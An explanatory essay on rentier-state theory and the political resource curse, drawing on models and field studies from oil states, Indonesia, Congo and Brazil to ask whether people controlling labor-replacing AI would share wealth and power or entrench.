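# Would a ruler made wealthy by AI share the gains or entrench? The evidence from oil and mineral states

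## Rentier states and the comparison with AI

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, usually from abroad, rather than from taxing its own people. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are the standard examples. Economists and political scientists have studied such states for more than fifty years, largely because they suspect that a government that doesn't need its citizens' money may not need to listen to them either. Scholars call the strong version of this idea the political resource curse, the claim that resource wealth, above all oil, makes governments less democratic or less accountable.

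Some writers on AI have applied this idea to their own subject, arguing that if machines did most of the work in an economy, whoever controlled them would be in roughly the same position as an oil ruler today. What oil rulers did with their money would then be the closest available evidence of how those in control of the machines might behave. In this comparison, the ruler is the person or small group that decides how to use the wealth, whether a monarch, a junta, a governing party or the heads of a company.

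### Rent, and states that live on it

In economics, rent is income well above the cost of producing something, which the owner earns by controlling something scarce. If a barrel of crude costs $10 to extract, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. If the price rises to $100, the rent rises to $90, even though the wells and crew are the same. Adam Smith observed that high rent is a result of a high price, whereas high wages and profits help to cause one. When a government receives this kind of rent without taxing anyone for it, the revenue is a windfall.

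Hossein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. Lenin and others had used the phrase much earlier for European countries that lived off loans to the rest of the world. Mahdavy applied it to states that regularly received substantial external rents, meaning payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments. These included oil royalties, Suez Canal fees and pipeline transit fees. He saw the years from about 1950 to 1956 as the turning point for the Middle East, and he noted that oil exports had little to do with what the rest of the domestic economy produced.

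Mahdavy wrote about economic development. The political side of the theory comes mainly from Hazem Beblawi, an economist who later served as Egypt's prime minister, and Giacomo Luciani. Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), which appeared in a book the two edited, describes four features of a rentier state. Rents predominate in its economy, though every economy has some. The rents come from abroad. Only a few people generate them, while everyone else distributes or spends the proceeds. The government is the main recipient.

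The rent has to come from abroad because a landlord who collects rent at home takes a share of what somebody else in the country produced, so a class of domestic rentiers presupposes a class of domestic producers. Foreign money can support a country that has hardly any. The definition also requires that few people do the work, so Beblawi would not call a country that lives on tourism a rentier state if most of its people work in hotels and restaurants, even though it sells a gift of nature to foreigners. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, by his figures, no more than 2 to 3% of the labor force worked in oil, which provided more than 90% of government revenue. Luciani called such governments "allocation states" because their main economic business is handing out money from abroad, and distinguished them from "production states", which have to live off what their own people make.

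In May 2026, Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* reduced this to three tests. The income must come from an external source, take little work to generate, and go mainly to the government. Daoud found several sources besides oil that pass: foreign aid to Jordan, the returns on the Gulf states' overseas investment funds, and Egypt's $35 billion deal in 2024 to sell a stretch of its north coast to investors led by an Abu Dhabi fund. Because rent doesn't have to be extracted from the ground, it is reasonable to ask about AI. But the more kinds of income the word covers, the less anyone can predict from the word alone, and Luciani himself has objected to treating rent as the whole explanation of how oil producers work.

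### Iraq

Iraq passes all three tests easily. Crude oil makes up 97% of its exports and about 90% of state income, according to figures Daoud takes from the International Monetary Fund's 2024 review of the country. The World Bank's *Iraq*, a country note from April 2026, estimates that oil made up 91% of goods exports, 88% of government revenue and 53% of GDP in 2025. By the World Bank's figures, all taxes, customs duties and fees together make up about an eighth of government revenue.

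Very few Iraqis work in oil production. A World Bank study covering 2007 to 2012 put the sector's share of the labor force at 1%. The figure is dated, but Daoud still describes oil extraction as employing only a small proportion of the workforce.

Iraq's experience in 2026 shows how much a rentier state depends on external conditions. Before Iran's war with the United States and Israel, roughly 95% of Iraq's oil exports passed through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Hormuz's Closure Exposes Iraq's Self-Inflicted Wounds* (2026). After the strait closed, oil export revenue fell from about $6.8 billion in February to around $1.5 billion in June, according to the Washington Institute's October analysis, *Iraq's Energy Challenges Amid the Hormuz Crisis*. The recovery was almost as abrupt. In November, Van Heuvelen's *Iraqi oil revenues hit two-year high on October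 export surge* (2026) reported that revenue had passed its highest level of the previous two years. Iraqi citizens had almost no part in either the fall or the rebound. Such a government has little need of its taxpayers, but it does need foreign buyers and an open sea lane, and it can lose them within weeks.

Iraq is also an example of a rentier state that is not a monarchy. It held parliamentary elections in November 2025, and its parties divide control of the state in proportion to the seats they win. "Rentier state" describes where a government's money comes from, not how the country chooses its government. Researchers disagree about whether the money affects that choice.

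### What oil replaces

Most rulers depend on ordinary people for at least five things: taxes, skilled work (without which there is little to tax), soldiers and police, officials to run the government, and votes. Where nobody votes, rulers instead need enough people to go along with the government that it doesn't have to force them every day.

Oil revenue almost completely replaces a ruler's need for taxes. It also replaces much of the need for citizens' skilled work, because oil production takes few workers and the ruler can use the revenue to hire foreigners for most other jobs. Beblawi described Gulf societies in which expatriates formed the core of the productive workforce but remained political outsiders. Such workers are in a weak position to bargain with the state because they have no political rights and it can send them home.

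Oil revenue pays soldiers and officials but cannot do their jobs, so even a very rich ruler of an oil state relies on people who might refuse an order.

A ruler with oil wealth still needs the population's acquiescence, but oil makes it easier to obtain. Oil money can pay for co-optation and repression at the same time. Co-optation means giving people money, jobs or services so that they do not oppose the ruler. Repression means using or threatening force, imprisonment, censorship or surveillance against opponents. The Arab Reform Initiative describes the Iraqi state as a redistributor of oil wealth "in exchange for social acquiescence", with the public payroll as one of the main channels. The exchange is lopsided, but the population still has something the ruler wants.

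Rentier theorists expect rentier states to lack accountability, meaning the ability of citizens or other institutions to find out what rulers do and punish them for it. Taxpayers have a reason to ask where their money went, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to answer. Beblawi observed that an oil state's budget is a program of spending with virtually no taxes on the population, and he thought citizens became far less demanding about political participation as a result. He based this argument on the historical link between taxation and representation but did not test it.

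### The same position, with machines

Labor-replacing AI means AI and robots that can do most paid work more cheaply than people, including the work of officials and soldiers. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that its owners would have the same incentives as the ruler of an oil state. In this account, powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power, by voting or by revolt. Owners of labor-replacing AI would earn their money from machines, so they would stop paying for schools, salaries and unemployment benefits that no longer brought them a return. The machines would also do the work of soldiers and officials, which oil never could, and this would weaken people's power to threaten those who rule them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan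 Kulveit and colleagues, extends a related worry from the economy to culture and the state.

This imagined income meets one of the three tests more or less by definition, since it takes little human work. It fails another, at least at first, because companies would be the main recipients rather than the government. Beblawi thought that when a few private owners hold the rent, either they use their economic power to seize political power or the political elite takes the rent from them. He was thinking of oil, which sits inside one country's borders. An AI company can spread its data centers over several countries, so a government might find it harder to take over. *The Intelligence Curse* allows for both kinds of ruler, with AI companies collecting rents from the whole economy and states living on the taxes those companies pay.

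AI fits the rentier model least well on the requirement that rent come from abroad. An AI company could earn most of its money at home, and the theory excludes domestic rent. It does so because domestic rent used to imply domestic producers, people who could strike, leave or demand a say. If machines did the producing, a country could have plenty of domestic rent without a working population behind it. AI income would then fail the requirement as written but still have the effect the requirement was designed to identify. Until then, the objection holds. As long as an AI company's customers are wage-earning households and firms that sell to them, its owners need other people to be productive.

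As of December 2026, AI still has not replaced most labor. Governments tax people's wages and rely on people to staff ministries and armies. Drago and Laine suggest a sensible way to tell when this changes: watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes of every kind made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of Saudi state revenue at 75%. Until the corporate tax share moves much closer to that level, the comparison with oil states is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist.

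### Sharing money and sharing power

A ruler with that technology could share the gains and entrench at the same time. Entrenchment means making one's hold on power harder to remove, and a ruler can do it by force, by changing the rules, or by paying people, which is a form of sharing. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the government buy land from prominent families at prices that bore little relation to its market value. Beblawi reads this as a deliberate attempt to give those families a vested interest in the new state. The purchases shared wealth with the families, and the ruler made them to secure his own position.

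The first of three separate questions is whether the ruler shares income, through cash, jobs, subsidies, clinics and schools. Much of this appears in budgets or in health and schooling statistics.

Sharing power is different from sharing wealth. Evidence that the ruler shares power would be elections that the ruler can lose, a parliament that can block the budget, or courts that rule against the government and are obeyed.

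It also matters whether the ruled can enforce their share of wealth or power. If a monthly payment exists only by the ruler's decree, the ruler can end it with another. Recipients of the same payment are much safer if an independent court will uphold the law behind it, or if the ruler knows that cutting it would bring the country to a standstill. Similarly, a parliament that the ruler can dissolve at will is worth much less to its voters than one that can remove the ruler.

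A generous monarch may share a great deal of income and no power, while an elected government may keep the oil money for itself until voters remove it. Daoud thinks the rulers of the Middle East have fairly consistently preferred seeking new rents to sharing power more widely, because "it's easier to give up money than power". This is one analyst's reading of one region, but if it is roughly right, a ruler's generosity is poor evidence of any willingness to be replaced. An AI company that promised every citizen a dividend would be promising to share income, but it would still be unclear who could sue if the payments stopped, or vote out the people who had stopped them.

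## When sharing pays a self-interested ruler

Even if money is easier to give up than power, a ruler still needs a reason to give up money. Economists and political scientists have looked for one using formal models of a ruler who wants only to stay in office and keep as much wealth as possible. Few real rulers are quite that selfish, but the assumption is useful because if such a ruler pays for clinics, his circumstances must explain it rather than his good nature. In most of the models, he shares either because citizens earn him money or because they could overthrow him.

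### Prosperity as a source of tax

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) draws on the case of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily but also used his army against bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argued that they were right to. A bandit who is passing through takes everything he can, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part, since people who keep some of their output will produce more for him to tax. He will also pay for public goods (things that benefit everyone, such as peace and order) as long as they raise taxable income enough.

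Suppose an autocrat collects a third of any rise in national income. He will keep spending on public goods as long as each extra dollar adds more than three dollars to national income. He would turn down a school that cost $1 million and added $2 million to national income, because his share would be about $670,000. A voting majority would tax less, because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax. Olson later worked out the mathematics with Martin McGuire.

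By the same arithmetic, a ruler with little stake in what citizens produce has little reason to invest in them. If he collected only 5% of any rise in income, the school would have to raise incomes by 20 times its cost for him to recover the money. If he collected nothing, he wouldn't build it however much it raised incomes.

Oil alone doesn't make a ruler lose interest in the school, though. A purely greedy ruler would take the oil money and keep taxing at the full rate, so the school would be worth as much to him as before. He loses interest only if citizens produce little worth taxing, or if he stops taxing them to avoid trouble, as Gulf rulers largely did.

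Olson's account also has difficulty explaining dictators who last for decades while their economies decay. Debs (2010), in the survey *Economic theories of dictatorship*, attributes this to Olson's assumption that a ruler's policies don't affect how long he stays in power. Most dictators lose office to members of their own government, and an official who runs a province well becomes a plausible replacement. A ruler may therefore prefer to rotate officials through short, uncertain postings, as rulers did in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire. This does great harm to growth but keeps rivals weak, so even a ruler who lives on taxes may not want very much prosperity.

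### A promise made under threat

In the nineteenth century, elites in several European countries gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a response to the threat of revolution.

In one model, a rich elite governs a poor majority, and every period is either calm or tense. In calm periods the poor would gain nothing by revolting, so the elite gives them nothing. In tense periods a revolt would destroy part of the country's wealth, but the poor would take the rest and the elite would lose everything. The elite can try to prevent this by paying the poor or by giving them the vote.

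Payments may not prevent a revolt, because the poor can see that they will stop once the tension passes. In a made-up example, the elite pays 10 in every tense year, and one year in 20 is tense. The poor then get an average of only 0.5 a year, and they may do better by revolting while they can. The elite could promise to keep paying in calm years, but the poor know it would have no reason to keep the promise. The vote solves this problem because the poor majority can then set taxes itself, in calm years as well as tense ones. Debs attributes the difference to institutions being more durable than policies, which a government can easily change. Acemoglu and Robinson simply assume that the elite can't take the vote back.

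If nine years in ten are tense, the same payment averages 9 a year. The poor can count on it, so the elite can keep them quiet without giving up power. The model's oddest result is that a well-organized population is less likely to get the vote, because it can rely on getting money. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. They later corrected the formal statement of these results, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) comments on the correction.

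Oil lets a ruler pay more in a year when revolt threatens, though it doesn't make his promises more believable. The elite in the model has to tax itself, and above a certain rate its members would move their assets into activities that the government can't tax. Oil revenue has no such limit, so an oil ruler should be able to buy off a revolt in some cases where this elite would have to extend the vote. But the oil is also part of what the rebels would win. Thad Dunning, whose version of the model Debs summarizes, adds that oil can make the rich less afraid of democracy, since voters with oil money to spend have less need to tax them.

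### Whom the ruler has to satisfy

A ruler can buy off some of the poor and ignore the rest. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) objected that Acemoglu and Robinson left no room for this. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the ruler must satisfy a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in office. The coalition may be a few dozen officers in a military junta or about half the voters in a democracy.

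The size of this coalition affects what the ruler buys. Private rewards, such as an inflated contract or a villa, go only to supporters, so their total cost rises with each added supporter. Public goods, such as clean air, cost the same however many people benefit. A ruler with 50 essential supporters will therefore rely mostly on private rewards, while one with five million will find public goods cheaper. People outside the coalition get only the public goods.

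Small coalitions also tend to be loyal. A challenger can offer the ruler's supporters more, but he can't convincingly promise to keep them on after he wins. If he can choose his inner circle from a large pool of people, a supporter who defects to him will probably be left out. The ruler can therefore pay his supporters less than a challenger would offer and keep the difference.

A ruler would also prefer to have fewer supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who took over the Iraqi presidency in July 1979 and six days later called the country's leading figures to a meeting. He announced a plot, probably fictional, and named 68 alleged members one by one. Guards took them away, and 22 were later executed. The men who remained, now part of a smaller coalition, cheered.

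Mass revolt is a separate danger. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, a companion paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, uses the term "coordination goods" for public goods that help people organize, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. A ruler who fears a revolt can provide more public goods, so fewer people want one, or restrict coordination goods, so fewer people can take part. Restricting them damages the economy, because people who can't communicate or move around freely also do less business. That damage reduces a ruler's revenue if he depends on taxes, but hardly affects him if his money comes from oil or foreign aid.

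In one numerical illustration, revolt is a credible threat only when the ruler's coalition has between 39 and 662 members. If the coalition is smaller, people are too poorly informed and connected to organize, and if it is larger, they are fairly content. Within that range, the ruler restricts public goods if his coalition has up to 494 members and expands them if it has more. Oil revenue typically widens the range, because people outside a small coalition can see how much they would gain under a different government. It also makes the ruler more likely to restrict public goods than to expand them.

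Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on historical data. Among governments facing revolutionary pressure, those with oil or aid revenue tended to reduce coordination goods and become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to expand these goods and democratize. The test measured freedoms and did not cover services such as clinics or schools. Their equations treat all public goods as one quantity, but a ruler can close newspapers and open hospitals in the same year, so the result is better evidence about whether rulers share power than about whether they share income.

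A ruler can even use money to keep people quiet without spending it. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier model a kleptocrat, a ruler who governs to steal. Two groups of producers could remove him if they acted together. If one group tries, he taxes it punitively and offers the proceeds to the other for staying loyal. Each group expects to lose this way, so neither tries, and he goes on exploiting both without paying the bribe. Oil revenue strengthens his position by increasing the bribe he could offer.

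### What office is worth

Oil also gives a ruler more to lose. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (Robinson, Torvik and Verdier, 2005) models a politician over two periods with an election in between. All the resource income goes to the government. The politician decides how much of the resource to extract before the election rather than after it, and how many people to hire into government jobs that produce less than private ones. Each hire improves his chance of winning, and so of controlling the oil income that arrives after the election, but he has to pay the wages out of money he could have kept.

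If the oil price rises permanently, the income he would get after the election is worth more, so he hires more people. If it rises only before the election, he extracts more oil right away, which leaves him less reason to stay in office, so he hires fewer. In this model, how much a ruler shares depends on the future revenue he expects, and a brief boom may leave citizens with less than they had before. He also extracts oil faster than is best for the country, because a rival may get what he leaves in the ground. The same results hold for a dictator who needs enough support to survive, since he can also win it by giving people jobs.

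The ruler offers jobs because voters wouldn't believe a promise of cash, knowing he would rather keep the money after the election. He can hand out jobs before the election and would find it hard to take them away afterwards.

Robinson, Torvik and Verdier acknowledged in a shorter 2013 note, also titled *Political foundations of the resource curse*, that they had specified the politician's payoff unreasonably. With a more sensible payoff, their original explanation of why he would keep his employees no longer works. The note's simplified model gives the same results about booms, but it assumes that he keeps them.

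### The calculation

One formula can express the choice facing a ruler who lives on oil. He chooses how much to spend on welfare, *s*, and on repression, *r*, so as to maximize:

*q*(*s*, *r*) × (*R* − *s* − *r*)

*R* is the ruler's revenue, and *q* is his chance of keeping power, which depends on both kinds of spending. He keeps whatever he hasn't spent if he stays in power, and gets nothing otherwise.

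The numbers below are invented. They assume that welfare costs more than repression and reduces the risk of overthrow by more.

| The ruler buys | Cost | Risk of overthrow | Payoff with revenue of 100 | Payoff with revenue of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40% | 60 | 600 |
| Repression | 10 | 25% | 67.5 | 742.5 |
| Welfare | 20 | 10% | **72** | 882 |
| Both | 30 | 5% | 66.5 | **921.5** |

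With revenue of 100, the ruler does best by buying welfare alone, which gives him a 90% chance of keeping 80. Adding repression would halve the remaining risk, but it would cost 10, which is more than the extra safety is worth. With revenue of 1,000, repression still costs 10, but he has much more to lose, so he buys both.

A ruler with revenue below 50 buys nothing, and one with revenue between 50 and 70 buys only repression, because it is cheaper than welfare. A poor ruler who comes into money might replace repression with welfare once his revenue passes 70, then bring repression back once it passes 210.

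Both rulers in the table spend 20 on their citizens, which is 20% of the poorer ruler's revenue and 2% of the richer one's. The amounts are equal partly because the example offers only one size of welfare program. If a larger program made revolt less likely, the richer ruler would spend more, but only until further spending did little to reduce the risk. What citizens receive depends on how much it takes to keep them from revolting, which can be a small share of a very large budget.

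Without any threat, the ruler keeps power whatever he does. With revenue of 100, his payoff is 100 if he buys nothing, 90 with repression, 80 with welfare and 70 with both. However rich he is, he never buys welfare, because the model holds *R* fixed, so healthier and better-educated citizens bring in no extra revenue. For Olson's tax collector, *R* would rise with *s*, so he might build the school even if nobody could threaten him.

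Treating overthrow as a payoff of zero probably understates how bad it is for the ruler. Debs notes that dictators are much more likely than democratic leaders to be exiled, jailed or killed after they lose office. If the ruler with revenue of 100 regarded overthrow as a loss of more than 110, he too would buy both welfare and repression, so fear of overthrow may have much the same effect on a ruler's choices as wealth.

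### Why rentier theorists expect generosity

Most formal models predict that a ruler who lives on rent will neglect his citizens. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, identify two reasons the modelers give. Health and education add less to the ruler's revenue than they would if he lived on taxes, and they leave citizens better equipped to challenge him.

Rentier state theorists in the tradition of Beblawi and Luciani instead expect oil governments to turn to co-optation almost automatically. Some oil states fit each view. But Eibl and Hertog note that the rentier theorists never explained in any detail why a ruler would choose to share, and that the modelers explained only why he would not.

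Eibl and Hertog propose that whether an oil ruler shares depends on the kind of threat he faces. They agree with the modelers that a ruler who faces no threat will share little. He has a reason to share when he faces a center-seeking threat, an organized mass movement that aims to take over the national government, because welfare can draw away the movement's supporters. He would rather offer welfare than elections because welfare leaves him in control of policy. A poorer government facing the same threat might have to choose between clinics and soldiers. Their comparison of countries around the world supports the argument.

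In the formula, welfare spending is worthwhile to the ruler only if *s* raises *q*. Separatists who want their own state are unlikely to change their minds because the national government has opened more clinics, so a ruler facing them has more reason to spend on *r*. Rivals inside the palace don't give him a reason to build clinics either, because he can pay them privately.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the payments stop once the danger passes. Eibl and Hertog, by contrast, expect welfare programs to last, partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. If that is right, a program can give citizens some protection that a one-time payment can't, even though they still have no vote.

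### What the models leave out

Some rulers may share because they think they should. Acemoglu and Robinson consider this "Enlightenment view", in which elites extended the vote because their values had changed. They accept that changed values probably played a part, as did rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class, especially when women got the vote. But they argue that fear of revolution was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to the poor.

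In Robinson and colleagues' 2005 model, the politician cares about his group's income, though less than his own. The group could be a clan, a party or an ethnic group. He hires only from that group, because outsiders know he would fire them after the election. Counting government jobs would therefore make such a ruler seem to share with the whole country when he was sharing only with his own group.

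The models leave out rulers who regard charity as a religious duty or want to be remembered as the founder of a modern country. Olson came closest to the second case. He observed that autocrats can spend far more than they could use themselves, and that most of the harm to society comes from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger territories. In the formula, all of this spending counts as money the ruler keeps. Some of it may still benefit citizens, for example if he builds a national university to impress foreigners.

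This makes the models hard to test on any one country, because a hospital looks the same in the budget whether the ruler built it out of fear or vanity. If the threat later disappeared, the difference would show, because only the frightened ruler would lose his reason to keep the hospital open.

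## Revenue without taxes and the power to demand accountability

Beblawi didn't test his idea that untaxed citizens demand less of their government. If he was right, paying taxes gives people a say even when nobody is threatening a revolution. Other researchers have since tested the idea, mostly in villages and small towns, where they can compare places or people that are similar except in where the public money comes from.

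### The bargain over taxes

The argument is that a ruler who needs tax revenue has to offer people something in return, such as a policy they want or a vote on how he spends the money. They can hide their income, move away or refuse to pay, and chasing them is expensive, so he can collect more cheaply if they agree to pay. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien formalized this argument in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985). In their model, the ruler concedes most to people whose wealth is easy to move. If a king raises taxes, a merchant can take his ships to another port, but a farmer can't move his land. The king therefore has more reason to consult merchants than farmers, even if both pay him the same amount.

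Taxpayers are also likely to watch where the money goes, because they have given up part of their earnings. Michael Ross, in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), argued that they compare what they pay with what they get, so high taxes might cause little trouble if the services were worth the money, and even a small tax could cause a lot if the services were terrible.

Rentier theorists expect a windfall to remove both the ruler's need to bargain and the citizens' reason to watch. In a later review of the evidence, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) writes that undemocratic governments often face demands for accountability when they raise taxes or cut subsidies, and that extra revenue from other sources lets them lower taxes and quiet those demands. *Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability* (2020) recounts how scholars have applied the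 same reasoning to foreign aid. Scholars have also applied it to grants that a national government sends to towns.

Untaxed citizens may fail to hold their ruler accountable for either of two reasons that are easy to confuse. They might lack motive, because they care less about money that was never theirs, or they might lack leverage, because they have no payment to withhold however much they care. If motive is the problem, publishing the budget or persuading people that the oil belongs to them might help. Neither would give any leverage to people whose ruler doesn't need their money, whether that ruler's income comes from oil or from labor-replacing AI.

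### A simulated tax in Indonesia

Psychologists have found that people mind losing a dollar more than failing to gain one. If so, citizens should be angrier when a government wastes their taxes than when it wastes oil money, which they never had.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested whether taxes motivate people in this way. She ran the experiment in Blora, a fairly poor farming district of Java that gets most of its budget from the national government and also has oil and gas. In the months before a 2010 election for district head, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages. People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part, then had to hand over 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district. People in the windfall group received 10,000 for taking part and paid nothing, so both groups ended up with the same amount.

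The canvassers then laid 10,000 rupiah on a board to represent the district's revenue per person. For the tax group, they emphasized the 4,000 that came from taxpayers, and for the windfall group, the 8,000 that came from sources such as national grants and natural resources. Half of each group also learned how the district spent its money. Participants had guessed that about 55% went to services and programs for citizens, but the real figure was about 30%.

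The tax made a small difference. In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget, compared with 76% of the windfall group. Paler also tested whether people would act when it took some effort. Everyone got a postcard on which they could ask the government to do better or say they were satisfied. Returning it meant walking to a mailbox, about ten minutes away on average. The two groups returned their cards at almost the same rate, a little under 80%.

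Among people who hadn't seen the spending figures, the balance of critical over satisfied cards was six percentage points higher in the tax group than in the windfall group. Among people who had seen them, the two groups did not clearly differ, because the windfall group had become just as critical. Seeing the figures had a much larger effect than the tax. It raised the share of people who thought their leaders were doing worse than expected by 43 percentage points in the windfall group and 45 in the tax group.

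Other researchers have since rerun the analysis using Paler's data and code. According to the entry for *Keeping the Public Purse* in FORRT's replication database, they reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, four of them only approximately. They checked the calculations but did not repeat the experiment in new villages.

Paler's experiment measures people's motive to monitor the budget. Both groups received the same kind of information, and the 4,000 rupiah came from the researcher, so keeping it could not have put pressure on the district. The results suggest that people care somewhat less about revenue they didn't pay, apparently because they feel less ownership of the budget, but three-quarters of the windfall group still wanted to monitor it. The experiment may understate the difference, since 93% of participants said their household had paid some tax in the previous year,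 and people who have never paid any might be less curious.

### Surveys in Africa and a real tax in Congo

McGuirk (2013) looked for the same pattern across 15 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, combining public opinion surveys with national data on resource rents. McGuirk proposed that leaders with large resource rents deliberately tax citizens lightly so that citizens will demand less of them. The working-paper version of *The Illusory Leader* reports that when rents rose, people thought the government enforced taxes less strictly, and that people who thought so were less likely to demand regular, open and honest elections. Both effects were stronger close to national elections, when a leader would gain most from voters demanding less.

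McGuirk's study covers more of the causal chain than Paler's experiment because it includes the ruler's decision to tax less as well as the citizens' response. But it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. McGuirk couldn't assign rents or taxes at random, and a government that has stopped collecting taxes may have changed in other ways that affect what people think of elections. Like Paler's experiment, the surveys measure whether people want accountability, not whether a government that depended on their taxes would have had to provide it.

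Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to neighborhoods chosen at random from 356. Most residents had never been asked for a formal tax before. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from almost nothing to about 12%. It also raised the share of residents who attended a government town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government by about five percentage points, an increase of nearly a third.

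Far more people received a demand for the tax than paid it, so Weigel's result may have little to do with losing money. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue and a greater responsibility to provide services. Being asked to pay seems to have convinced some of them that the government was worth talking to. This is evidence that taxes motivate people to engage with the government, but it doesn't show that the government gave them anything in return.

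### What Brazilian towns did with the money

Brazil is a better place to study what officials do with a windfall. Its national government gives towns grants based on population brackets, so a town of 10,189 people gets a third more than a town of 10,188 in the same state. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) compares towns just above and just below such thresholds, because these towns should be alike in almost everything except the grant. It measures corruption using the national government's audits of randomly selected towns.

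In the June 2012 version of the paper, a 10% increase in transfers raised the share of towns with any of a broad range of violations by 4.7 percentage points, and the share with severe violations by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's challengers with a college degree fell by 2.7 points, and the mayor's chance of reelection rose by 4 points. Ross reports a larger effect on corruption from the same study, 10 to 12 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

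The explanation Brollo and colleagues offer has little to do with taxes. In their model, a mayor with a budget *τ* steals *r* and spends the rest on services. The value of those services to voters is:

*g* = *θ*(*τ* − *r*)

Here *θ* is the mayor's competence. Voters can see the services but not the theft or the competence, so they judge him by what he delivers. Suppose his competence is 1, and voters assume he steals nothing. If he takes 10 from a budget of 100, they see services worth 90 and estimate his competence at 0.9. If he takes 10 from a budget of 200, they see services worth 190 and estimate it at 0.95, so the same theft lowers their estimate by half as much. Real voters would allow for some theft, but a bigger budget would still make it harder to notice.

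The larger opportunities for theft also change who runs for office. Educated people have more to lose if auditors catch them, so the extra money mainly attracts candidates with less education. The mayor then faces weaker opponents and can steal more and still win. Brollo and colleagues found some direct support for this account. Voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above a threshold, where the grants were larger.

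These results therefore don't measure voters' motive or leverage to hold the mayor accountable. In the model, voters care about services as much as ever and can still vote him out, but they can't tell how much he stole. The source of the money also makes no difference, so a mayor who doubled his budget by raising taxes would have the same room to steal, unless taxpayers watched him more closely.

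Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, reran the analysis on a smaller sample and again found that larger transfers increased serious corruption. Jiang found no robust effect on challengers' education or on reelection, though a smaller sample makes such effects harder to detect. However, using a second method that followed towns over time, Jiang found less corruption, broadly defined, in towns that received more than their formula share. Jiang suggests the national government may have given extra money to better-run towns. On this evidence, the finding about serious corruption is considerably more secure than the one about candidates.

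Some of this money does benefit the public. Brollo and colleagues cite earlier work by Stephan Litschig, who found that larger federal transfers in the 1980s increased spending on public schools and improved literacy.

Oil royalties seem to have produced less. Royalties from Brazil's offshore fields go to coastal towns, so Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared coastal towns with and without oil. The oil towns received more revenue and reported spending correspondingly more on housing, schools, health, transport and payments to households. But household surveys and administrative records showed much smaller improvements than the reported spending implied, and sometimes none. VoxEU's summary of the study, *Oil windfalls and living standards*, discusses the gap under the heading "Missing money".

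Some of the money probably paid for jobs. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, found that royalties greatly increased the number of municipal employees but did not significantly improve education or the supply of health services. Robinson and colleagues' model of patronage would predict roughly this. The royalties also gave incumbents a large advantage at the next election, but it didn't last beyond one electoral cycle. Perhaps voters took a few years to notice how little they were getting from the royalties. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, confirm that royalties help incumbents win reelection where institutions are weak.

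Some of these towns have kept receiving oil money but remain poor. Agência Pública's *Towns awash with oil royalties are still among the poorest in Brazil* (2025) reported that in some of them one in four people still lived below the poverty line. Presidente Kennedy and Campos dos Goytacazes, which have together received billions in royalties, still had poor sanitation, poor healthcare and corruption scandals. The report doesn't show how the towns would have fared without oil, but Caselli and Michaels's comparison suggests that they would not have been much worse off.

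Voters in all these towns could remove their mayors, but it took an outside auditor or a household survey to find out where the money went. People under an unelected ruler may have neither a vote nor an outside auditor, so the Brazilian evidence may understate what a windfall does in a dictatorship. A mayor also differs from a dictator in that a national government can prosecute him.

### Windfalls that didn't lower taxes

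If a windfall weakens accountability by freeing people from taxes, taxes should fall when the money arrives. They apparently didn't in Brazil, where VoxEU notes that tax cuts didn't offset the royalties. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* found the same in Indonesia, where a 1999 reform gave some districts a share of natural resource revenue. Compared with districts just across the provincial border, those that received the windfall spent more but didn't lower local taxes.

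Something other than tax relief, plausibly poor information, must therefore explain the corruption and missing services in Brazil. These results are weaker evidence about national rulers, because Indonesian districts have little authority over taxes and couldn't have cut them very far. A king or president with oil revenue can abolish an income tax or never introduce one.

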